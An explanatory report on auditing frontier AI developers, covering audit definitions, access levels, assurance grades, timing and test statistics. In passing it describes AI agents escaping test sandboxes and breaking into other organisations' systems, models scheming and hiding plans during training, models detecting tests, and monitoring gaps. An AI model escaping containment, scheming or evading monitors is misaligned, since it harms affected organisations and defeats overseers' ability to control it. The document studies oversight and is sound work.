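# Audits, Stakeholder Review and Procedural Checks on Frontier AI Developers

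## What audits and procedural checks are, and how they are expected to reduce harm

Audits, stakeholder review and procedural checks are ways to examine the companies that build frontier AI, and to delay their riskier decisions, before anyone is harmed. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them and by the developer's revenue. The few companies that build these systems decide what to test, how much risk is acceptable and when to release. Most of the people who will be affected have no part in these decisions and little information about them.

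The case for outside scrutiny starts with that lack of information. A company can publish a test score without the conditions of the test, and a reader has no way of telling whether it kept worse results back. Sometimes developers do let outsiders look deeper. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how this usually goes: a private one-off contract, with terms the public rarely sees, and a developer with a large say over timing, scope and publication. (Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that test AI systems, which gives them experience of such arrangements and also a stake in there being more of them.)

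Outsiders cannot rely on publication alone to check a developer's work. Developers already withhold details of their work on chemical and biological threats because those details could help someone build a weapon, and much of what they could safely release would mean little to a non-specialist. Some systems never leave the company, so tests of public products cannot cover them. The developer's own assurances are not enough either. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, notes that companies often keep their internal evaluations private and may go easier on themselves than an outsider would. It adds that pressure to disclose these evaluations may make them less rigorous.

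### What the terms mean

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, sometimes for nearly identical work. As a result, someone who asks for an audit may get an evaluation, which provides a measurement but not a judgment of whether the result is acceptable.

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does or can do, whoever runs it. For example, METR, a non-profit, runs evaluations to measure whether AI models have dangerous capabilities. An audit is a structured examination that checks claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A 2021 New York City law requires a "bias audit" of AI hiring tools, and the city's rules set out what the audit must contain. Auditors often use evaluations as evidence, but a measured error rate of, for example, 4% becomes a finding only after someone has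 set an acceptable rate.

Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a slightly different distinction in notes posted to the forum LessWrong. He separates generating facts, as METR does when it tests capabilities, from analysing evidence, as METR did when it reviewed the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills seem so different, and finds it odd that Brundage and colleagues, among others, group them together.

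Assurance is the justified confidence that an assessment gives to people who cannot check for themselves. For example, the testing organisation UL puts its safety mark on about 22 billion products a year, and shoppers rely on that mark when they buy appliances such as toasters. Because assurance comes in degrees, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers.

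In a stakeholder review, people with differing interests in a system, including those it may harm, examine it or advise on it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Outsider Oversight* that makers of policing software naturally focus on the police, who use it, although people in the policed neighbourhoods may want something quite different. A developer would be holding a stakeholder review if it showed those residents the software and heard their objections before release.

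A procedural check is a step, such as a review, a sign-off or a waiting period, that must happen before a decision takes effect. One example is the US Food and Drug Administration's examination of a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. The examination may look exactly like an audit, but it counts as a check because the sale has to wait for it.

Reviews also differ in who conducts them. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide to testing and certification from the US standards agency NIST, gives the usual categories. The first party is the supplier, the second party is the purchaser or user, and a third party is independent of both and has no interest in their dealings. An ethics team that examines its own company's product is conducting a first-party review. A city that has face-recognition software checked for bias as a term of its purchase is conducting a second-party review. As an example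 of a third-party reviewer, Raji and colleagues give Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar.

That last example seems to fit three different labels, depending on the source. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of AI auditing in the European Union, reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract with the developer, so a non-profit that Facebook engaged would be a second party. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* lists what appears to be the same Myanmar assessment as a case of a firm auditing itself. In the most common usage, a third party is an assessor that belongs neither to the developer nor to its customers or business partners, but this definition doesn't specify who pays. Raji and colleagues sensibly conclude that one should look at the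 arrangement rather than the label: who chose the auditor, who paid, what the auditor could see, and what anyone had to do afterwards.

### Routes from scrutiny to less harm

A theory of change is an account of the steps by which an activity should lead to its goal. The most detailed one for this field is Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*. Apollo tests AI systems for deception and dangerous capabilities, so it is describing its own work. The paper sorts audits by what the auditor examines. Auditing the plan for training a model may prevent a dangerous system from being created. Testing the trained system may keep it away from tools or users with which it would do damage. Deployment audits examine who should get access and on what terms. Security audits examine who could gain access without permission and whether the system could escape. Governance audits examine the institutions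 involved, including regulators and auditors.

Audits and procedural checks reduce harm most directly by finding defects. Auditors need not find them all, since each one they catch before release is one fewer in use. Apollo Research makes a larger claim. Without good tests, it argues, a developer may learn only after release that its system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, and the first such mistake could be a catastrophe. Good tests let the developer fail in the laboratory, change the method and try again, as engineers do in other fields. There is some evidence for the more modest claim. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. How much these outside testers added depends on whether the developers' own staff would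 soon have caught the same problems.

Scrutiny may also deter neglect. A developer that expects an audit, and expects to lose money or reputation by failing it, has a reason to take more care beforehand. This could reduce harm even in years when the auditor finds nothing, but it is very hard to observe, because a clean report might mean either that deterrence worked or that the auditor did poor work.

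Audits can also help a careful developer prove that it is careful. Safety work costs money, while claims of safety cost almost nothing, so a careless competitor can make the same claims and charge less. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, the careful firm bears the expense without reward. An audit that a careless firm would fail helps buyers distinguish them. Government purchasers can ask for such an audit, and a company can use it in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. Insurers, some of whom now exclude AI-related harms altogether, can use it to set prices. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says outside assessments may build confidence in safety claims and add expertise and independence of method.

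Apollo Research is more worried about the use of audits in court. A developer might use its auditor to deflect blame after an accident, or do less safety work of its own because it expects the auditor to catch mistakes. An audit protects the company that passes it, and whether that protection is deserved depends on whether a negligent company would also have passed.

Audits can also reduce harm by informing laws. Legislators have trouble writing rules about dangers that nobody has demonstrated. If a test showed a model breaking into computer systems better than any human, it would be more persuasive than a warning that this might happen. Findings can also change what a government measures. Raji and colleagues report that the US government's regular tests of face-recognition software did not measure differences between demographic groups until outside researchers published *Gender Shades*,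 an audit that did. The government's testers then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

Finally, scrutiny takes time, and the delay can itself be useful. Apollo Research hopes that audits will sometimes postpone a release or a training run, giving safety researchers longer to work. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their scope or approve early to keep a launch on schedule. They also cite psychological research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. A waiting period or sign-off that managers cannot skip gives staff with doubts a set time when someone must listen to them, while the decision can still change. This doesn't help if staff have no objections or lack the standing to raise them.

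Audits also delay developers, and if only some companies submit to them, the conscientious ones lose time and money relative to the rest. Apollo Research expects that most developers will avoid slow and expensive audits unless the law requires them. It also says it assumes that regulators will require action after a worrying result, that only a handful of organisations will be able to build the most powerful systems, that a system cannot escape during training, before auditors examine it, and that capabilities will not jump so suddenly that every test fails at once.

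### The four links, and what deters a developer

For an audit to correct a problem, the auditor must get access to the place where the problem lies, detect it, and report it, and then someone must act. Accounting has long used detection and reporting to define audit quality. In a 1981 definition quoted in *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021), DeAngelo defined it as the joint probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it.

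The same study shows that auditors can fail at reporting problems as well as at detecting them. The three researchers reviewed enforcement releases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and class-action lawsuits against auditors, covering deficient audits of 294 companies. The most common allegation, in 200 cases, was that the auditor had not gathered enough competent evidence. In 156 cases the auditor was accused of failing to express an appropriate opinion, and in 122 of lacking independence from the client. The parties mostly settled these allegations without a trial, and because the sample contains only audits identified as deficient, it cannot show how common bad audits are.

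The first and last links need more attention in AI than in accounting. Every established audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed, from nursing-home inspection to company accounts, gives auditors some access to confidential material, but outside examiners of AI products have often had none.

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose an auditor has an 0.8 chance of getting access to a given problem, an 0.6 chance of detecting it, an 0.7 chance of reporting it, and that someone then acts with a probability of 0.5. The chance that the audit corrects the problem is

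0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.168

or about one in six. None of the four figures looks disastrous by itself. The multiplication is valid only if each figure is conditional on the step before: 0.6 is the chance of detection once the auditor has access, 0.7 the chance of a report once the auditor has detected the problem, and so on. Averages from unrelated audits would not do, because the links may well go together. A company that is reluctant to open its files may also be reluctant to act on what the auditor finds there.

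Perfect detection would raise the result from 0.168 to 0.28, which still leaves nearly three in four problems uncorrected. Making action certain instead would raise it to 0.336. This suggests that too much of the effort goes into better tests.

Repeating audits also improves the chance of finding a deficiency, within limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from data protection in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching any given deficient control is then 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit, and 1 − (1 − 0.32)³, or about 0.69, over three annual audits. This calculation treats the audits as independent, but an auditor who has no method for finding a certain kind of defect will miss it every year. Three years is also a long time in a field where, according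 to Brundage and colleagues, a correct conclusion can become misleading within weeks.

Deterrence has its own condition. A developer that weighs only costs will fix a defect when

cost of the fix < chance of exposure × loss from exposure

With the same invented figures, the first three links give a chance of exposure of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336. If exposure would cost the developer $10 million, the expected loss is $3.36 million, and a fix that costs $2 million is worth making. Now suppose the developer loses the $10 million only if someone acts on the report, say by imposing a fine or cancelling a contract, and that this happens half the time. The expected loss falls to $1.68 million, which is less than the fix costs, so the developer leaves the defect in place. Weak follow-up therefore leaves reported problems unfixed and also removes the reason to prevent them.

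*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* splits the loss into a fine and other losses, and concludes that regulators get more from raising the chance of detection than from raising the fine. This follows from the algebra, because doubling the chance of detection doubles the whole expected loss, while doubling the fine doubles only part of it. Real developers have other motives, and some would fix the defect anyway. Outsiders should worry that the inequality includes harm to them only to the extent that it causes the developer a loss.

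### Audit-washing

The main objection to audits and procedural checks is that a weak audit can do harm, rather than just little good, because people trust it. The German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, calls it audit-washing, after greenwashing, when a company uses a weak or narrow audit to gain trust that the audit does not justify.

A few more invented figures show how that could happen. Suppose that 300 out of every 1,000 models have a serious defect, and that auditors expose a defect with the earlier probability of 0.336 and never raise a false alarm. They expose about 101 of the 300. The other 199 get a clean report, along with the 700 sound models. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious defect from 30% to about 22%. (If access, detection and reporting each succeeded 95% of the time, it would fall to about 6%.) If buyers take a clean report to mean that a model is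 safe, and so use it in twice as many hospitals, they put more patients at risk from defects than if nobody had run an audit, even if the developers fix every defect the auditors expose.

The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtains an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The German Marshall Fund recounts that Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google several times in the period under review. Such assessments are easy to pass because they measure a firm against its own goals. Raji and colleagues cite the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if that claim was correct, it had no bearing on the lawsuits over how the company had collected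 its images of faces.

The German Marshall Fund's main case study is less clear-cut. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil-rights groups, Facebook commissioned an audit of its record on civil rights. The auditors' scathing 89-page final report came out in July 2020. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them. The audit seems unlikely to have created false confidence, given the headlines, and the German Marshall Fund itself describes the auditors as independent. Access, detection and reporting all seem to have worked, but no one had the power to make Facebook act on the proposals.

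*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) calls current approaches to AI auditing potentially "actively harmful". It argues that internal audit easily turns into safety-washing, and that standards the industry writes for itself lack credibility and undermine other efforts. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is the New York hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

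Supporters of auditing concede most of this. Apollo Research, for example, accepts that audits might do net harm by creating false confidence. Supporters disagree with the harsher critics about whether good design can prevent that harm, and their proposals for telling a sound audit from a weak one overlap a good deal. The German Marshall Fund, which wants more audits, recommends asking who conducted the audit and with what access, what part of the system they examined and when, why they examined it, and how, meaning by what published standard. A self-audit without a standard fails on who conducted it and how.

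Other proposals concern the report itself. An auditor of a frontier developer will often reach a conclusion from secret material and publish only the conclusion. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering" but does not mean it as an insult, since it may be the only way to tell the public anything. Readers of such a report cannot retrace the reasoning, so they need to know what it was based on. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for reports on AI evaluations, would have auditors state their justification, limitations and assumptions. Bogen would also have them disclose which version of the system they examined and decide, before running a test, what result would be a cause for concern. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to expire when its assumptions no longer hold.

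The sharpest difference is over who should control audits and how much power they should carry. Apollo Research wants regulators, not developers, to choose the auditors and to be able to block a release based on the findings. Otherwise, it says, "there is not much point in doing audits". The Frontier Model Forum also calls for rigorous outside assessment, but "where appropriate", with the developer engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results.

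## What auditors examine and how much access they need

Auditors can find problems only in what they examine. A frontier developer has models, products, computers, security systems and managers, and an accurate assessment of one can mislead readers about the others.

### From the model to the company

The smallest thing to audit is the model, the trained network that turns an input into an output. A very large file of numbers, called weights, stores what it has learned. Auditors can test, for example, whether the model will write malicious code or how often it makes up facts.

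Customers usually use a model as part of a product, which adds hidden instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, and tools such as web search. Two products built on the same model can carry quite different risks. For example, a product that can only chat may give bad advice about deleting files, while one that can run commands may delete them.

Auditors also examine the company's computers and security to find out who could copy the weights and whether the company is running a large training run it has not disclosed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the product's filters, so weak security can undo much of the careful work on the product. Finally, auditors examine who in the organisation can approve a release, what happens when a junior engineer raises a warning, and whether people follow the written rules when a launch is late.

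Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its models and products, computing hardware and governance. They would have auditors cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures, and found that it covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. They deliberately left out slower social changes, such as people losing skills they hand over to machines.

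Actual assessments have been much narrower. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical process in which a developer's staff assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can support either stage, but neither stage examines how the company makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice at the end of 2025 and found that outside assessors concentrated on models and seldom looked at safety culture or governance.

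Research on auditing whole AI systems is also at an early stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of this literature, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. About two thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals, and over half the documents did not specify the auditor's role. The review concludes that most of this work resembles evaluation more than audit.

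### How an accurate test can mislead

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

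Even if an auditor had tested every OpenAI product before its release and correctly found that none would do such a thing, the finding would not have helped, because the danger came from a model that was never going to be a product.

Company-wide figures can mislead too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that OpenAI reported its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic, but that the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in. Even a gap that small is not very reassuring if it includes the tests where models practise hacking.

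Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor treats a part as if it were the whole. This can happen because a company has dozens of models and the auditor sees only the best-behaved one, or because someone changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm inside a program that chains many small steps together. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model weights exposed.

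An audit doesn't have to cover everything. A three-week test of one model is worth having, provided that its conclusion is about that model. Quoting that conclusion as a verdict on the whole company is misleading.

### Kinds of access, from queries to interviews

With query access, also called black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. Developers sometimes give a little more access, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible word, or a version with the filters switched off, which shows what could happen if the safeguards failed.

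*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that the same method works on any model, whatever its internal design, that tests are easy to repeat, and that the developer reveals less than it would with deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That now looks too strong, since some models can detect when they are being tested.

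A single dangerous answer to an auditor's query proves that the model can give one, but even a thousand harmless answers don't prove that it can't, because the auditor may have asked in the wrong way.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) is the best-known case for giving auditors more than query access. Audits of the leading systems at the time relied mainly on queries. Casper and colleagues argued that access to a model's internals, known as white-box access, would let auditors run stronger attacks on it, interpret what it was doing and train it further. They also argued that information about how the developer had built the model would help auditors choose better tests.

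Someone trying to trick a model through queries alone, for example, has to guess at wordings and see what comes back. With access to the model's internals, they can calculate which small changes to the input would push it towards the forbidden answer, and try those. If that search also fails, there is much better reason to think the model is robust.

Later evidence mostly supports Casper and colleagues, though the advantage of greater access varies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. They also cite a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that did not. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most outside evaluators still had the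 same access as an ordinary user.

#### Fine-tuning and internals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. An auditor can use it to train away the model's habit of refusing and then test for capabilities that queries alone may never reveal. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers this especially valuable when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or anyone can download its weights. In those cases, somebody else will later try the same thing.

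An auditor with full white-box access can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The auditor can check these numbers for signs that the answer is false, without relying on the answer itself.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much such access helps auditors. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the job of a human auditor. They varied how many of the target model's layers the probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, as a measure of computing power.

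For one task, the probe had to estimate how unequally a model treated two groups:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps to test this. More queries and a larger probe helped more than access to internals, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. In a second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent, and access to internals was decisive. In the last task, which was to detect lies by four large language models, giving the probe access to one hidden layer helped a lot, and access to more layers added little. On kinds of lie that were not in the probe's training data, more access did not always help, but a larger probe did.

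Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can bargain over access, so an auditor who cannot have the weights might ask for more queries or computing power instead. This advice is useful for a fairness audit, but less so when the auditor suspects the company of cheating. Access to the model's internals mattered most in that task, and a company that cheats would presumably be willing to offer more queries to avoid giving that access. Two of the three experiments used small models built for the purpose, and none tested for dangerous capabilities. A better probe might also have done more with the same access.

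#### Training records

Some of what happens during training leaves no visible trace in the finished model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while pursuing another aim. Scheming can increase during training and then become hidden, because the model stops writing down its plans or learns to phrase them innocently. An auditor who tests only the final version would miss it, but one who also tests versions saved during training could see the behaviour increase and then suspiciously disappear.

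Records can also expose mistakes in training. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had made a model's rewards depend partly on its written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Developers read this reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and rewarding it may teach a model to write what the grader likes instead of what it is working out. Auditors would struggle to discover this error by questioning the finished model.

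Auditors can check records of computing use for signs that a company has been training models it did not declare. If the company's chips did far more work than its declared projects would need, an auditor has reason to ask what the rest was for.

#### Documents and people

To check whether a company followed its own rules, an auditor needs internal risk assessments, incident reports, release checklists and records of decisions, because testing the company's models cannot show this. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal review by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR could therefore compare the company's case with that team's assessment of it.

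Companies write their own documents, so one objection is that these are useless unless the auditor can also question the people behind them. This objection is strong. Brundage and colleagues observe that an auditor can make little sense of internal papers without knowing who produced them and under what incentives. Charnock and colleagues add that staff know things that nobody wrote down, such as which safeguards they distrust, and that sitting in on a meeting may show that decisions do not follow the written process.

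Records can be useful even without interviews. An automatic log of what an AI agent did, for example, is evidence even if every engineer refuses to discuss it. Interviews can also mislead, because staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places where the auditor cannot follow. An auditor who has both can check one against the other. In its 2025 review, METR had written answers and interviews as well as documents.

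The field's minimum standard is AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that AEF-1 sets conditions for access to systems, data and documentation, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the systems. The paper proposes that auditors check whether those people understand what they are building, which it says no other proposal covers.

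Auditors can find some flaws only by working on the company's live systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, including one that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with the company's infrastructure. No document described these weaknesses, so requesting documents would not have revealed them. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get roughly the access of an employee who does similar work, usually in the company's offices. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more of these assessments.

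### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. A very thorough audit could still find that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Scope | Access | Reliance on the company's word | Duration | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
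| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Heavy: the auditor takes most statements at face value | A few weeks to a few months | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Some internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | Partial: the auditor assumes that samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it | Months at least | The company's own tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules in the cases examined |
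| AAL-3, high | In principle, everything the company does | Full internals, training data and computing records; any process or relevant employee | Slight: the auditor still assumes that the monitoring tools work | Several years | There was no large undisclosed training run, and most concealment would have come to light |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including the hardware and the audit's own tools | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Almost none | Continuous | The company kept to agreed limits, even on the assumption that it tried to cheat |

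The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors can catch carelessness, exaggeration and gaps between policy and practice, but a company that tried to deceive them would have a good chance of succeeding. AAL-3 should expose most deception, and AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, for example.

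They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible with January 2026 methods. They think that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year, but call these figures highly uncertain.

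At AAL-1, the level they recommend for everyone, the auditor largely trusts what the company tells it. They admit that people in some other fields would not call this an audit, but defend it as better than self-assessment alone. That seems fair, as long as nobody describes a company that has had an AAL-1 audit simply as "audited".

A single grade also combines depth of access, scope and duration. METR's three weeks at Anthropic involved deeper access to one internal system than AAL-1 calls for, but covered only part of that system and lasted no longer than an AAL-1 audit. Readers would learn more from a plain description of what the evaluator saw than from a grade.

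### Access against security

Developers have legitimate reasons to resist giving access. Even ordinary queries can help a competitor copy a model's abilities or help an attacker extract its training data. Deeper access is riskier. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that someone who can read a model's internal calculations may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights.

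One remedy is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let auditors run their tests through a controlled interface. Another is to have auditors work at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues argue that this is often safer than remote access, which involves sending login details over the internet, where someone may steal them. The developer can also supply the laptops, log what the auditors do and stop them from taking copies away. The European Central Bank already inspects banks this way. Its inspectors get a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not change them.

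A developer can also limit which auditors see which information. In company mergers, a "clean team" studies the other side's confidential data but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for audits, in which only some auditors see the most sensitive material, or different auditors examine different parts of the company. This protects secrets, but an auditor who sees only one part is more likely to mistake it for the whole. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine the findings.

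Auditors may also carry secrets to their next employer. US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work for a bank they have examined. Charnock and colleagues note that auditors bound by similar rules could pose less risk than the developer's own staff, who may be free to go straight to a competitor.

Technical remedies also exist, but they are less mature. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that can run a test while hiding the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. OpenMined, which makes software for this, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

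Outside testing can itself be dangerous. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that models in its own cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through badly configured test environments and broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company has resumed outside cybersecurity evaluations under new rules. By default, partners must run these tests in a sandbox with no internet connection except to the model itself, and must check the set-up before each test.

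Legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the company to hand over a report it had commissioned from a security consultant. A developer that opens its incident files to an auditor may therefore help create evidence against itself. Some of this risk is unavoidable, because an audit has little value unless it can produce findings that embarrass the company. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreed procedures for redaction and for handling court orders, but they say developers will mostly have to live with the risk.

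Most of these protections also give the developer power over the auditor. For example, in the outside review of the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the review was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. This addresses the concern about redaction, but not the concern about information the investigators never saw.

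The investigators were also short of time and staff. The evidence included roughly 1,300 transcripts of agent activity and 1.2 million messages that the agents had posted on a shared board, far too much for three people to read. The investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. Around 10% of the activity under investigation was missing from the transcripts, and greater access could not recover what had never been recorded.

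Developers can also refuse access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing: if a company withholds something without good reason, the auditor should count this against it when reaching a conclusion. That gives a company a reason to cooperate during an audit, but not to agree to one.

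### When to audit and when a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how fast its subject changes, since a company's management may stay much the same from year to year while its product can change several times in a week. Auditors would look closely at governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, release or serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest changes, such as new filter settings or shifts in a product's behaviour, and raise an alarm.

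Periodic audits are the easiest to plan, and each one lets auditors check whether the company fixed the problems found in the last. Illinois has chosen yearly audits for large developers. But the company knows when the auditors are coming, so it can tidy its files and coach its staff beforehand. A dangerous model may also arrive just after the auditors leave.

Event-triggered audits put effort where the risk has just changed. But somebody has to define the events, and in most cases only the developer will know that one has happened. Some triggers, such as incidents, are good reasons for a review but may come after the damage is done.

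Audits that take place only when the developer chooses to invite them are the weakest arrangement, since companies may invite auditors when they expect a good result. Surprise inspections, which food and drug regulators and the International Atomic Energy Agency use, are the opposite extreme. They give the best view of an ordinary working day and encourage good behaviour all year. They are awkward for AI developers because vetting visitors and preparing secure laptops takes time, and staff might have to interrupt a large training run.

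Charnock and colleagues argue that auditors should already have a continuous presence at AI developers. Some US regulators do this in other industries. The nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and federal bank supervisors keep a permanent presence at the largest banks. Auditors who stay learn how the company works, can look into a problem on the day it appears, and can check whether a fix lasts. But they may also grow too friendly with the people they examine, and few organisations can spare staff for a permanent posting. Where continuous presence is impossible, Charnock and colleagues would accept regular reviews, with extra ones after major changes, but only as a temporary substitute.

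The argument for continuous auditing is that findings go out of date quickly. A finding expires when any fact it depended on changes. Suppose an auditor tests one version of a chatbot, with its filters on and no ability to run code, and concludes that it cannot carry out a cyberattack. If the company then lets the chatbot run code, the finding stops applying that day, even if the certificate remains valid for months.

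Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the product. If one of these changes in a way that matters, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until someone has reviewed it again. It is hard to decide which changes matter. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it counts, but there is no agreed equivalent for changes to an AI system. If the threshold is too low, certificates will lapse so often that people will ignore them.

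Some evaluators already tie their conclusions to a particular version of a developer's report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about the model Claude Opus 4.6, applies to the version dated 11 February. METR's second review, under the same title, applies to a version Anthropic shared on 3 March. Readers can see which text METR judged, but it is harder for them to know whether the company has since changed the system itself. An AAL-1 auditor has to take the company's word for that, while an AAL-2 auditor checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using.

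## What safety tests can and cannot establish

If an auditor with good access tests the right version of a model and sees nothing go wrong, the result shows only how the model behaved on the inputs tested. Buyers and regulators want to know how often the model will do harm in use and how serious that harm will be. To answer them, the auditor has to assume that the sample was large enough, that the tests resembled real use and measured the right thing, that the testers tried hard enough to find failures, and that nobody has changed the system since.

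### What a clean sample allows

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact formula:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The shortcut 3/n, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect.

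Three thousand trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If people use the product a million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the auditor would need three million trials without a failure.

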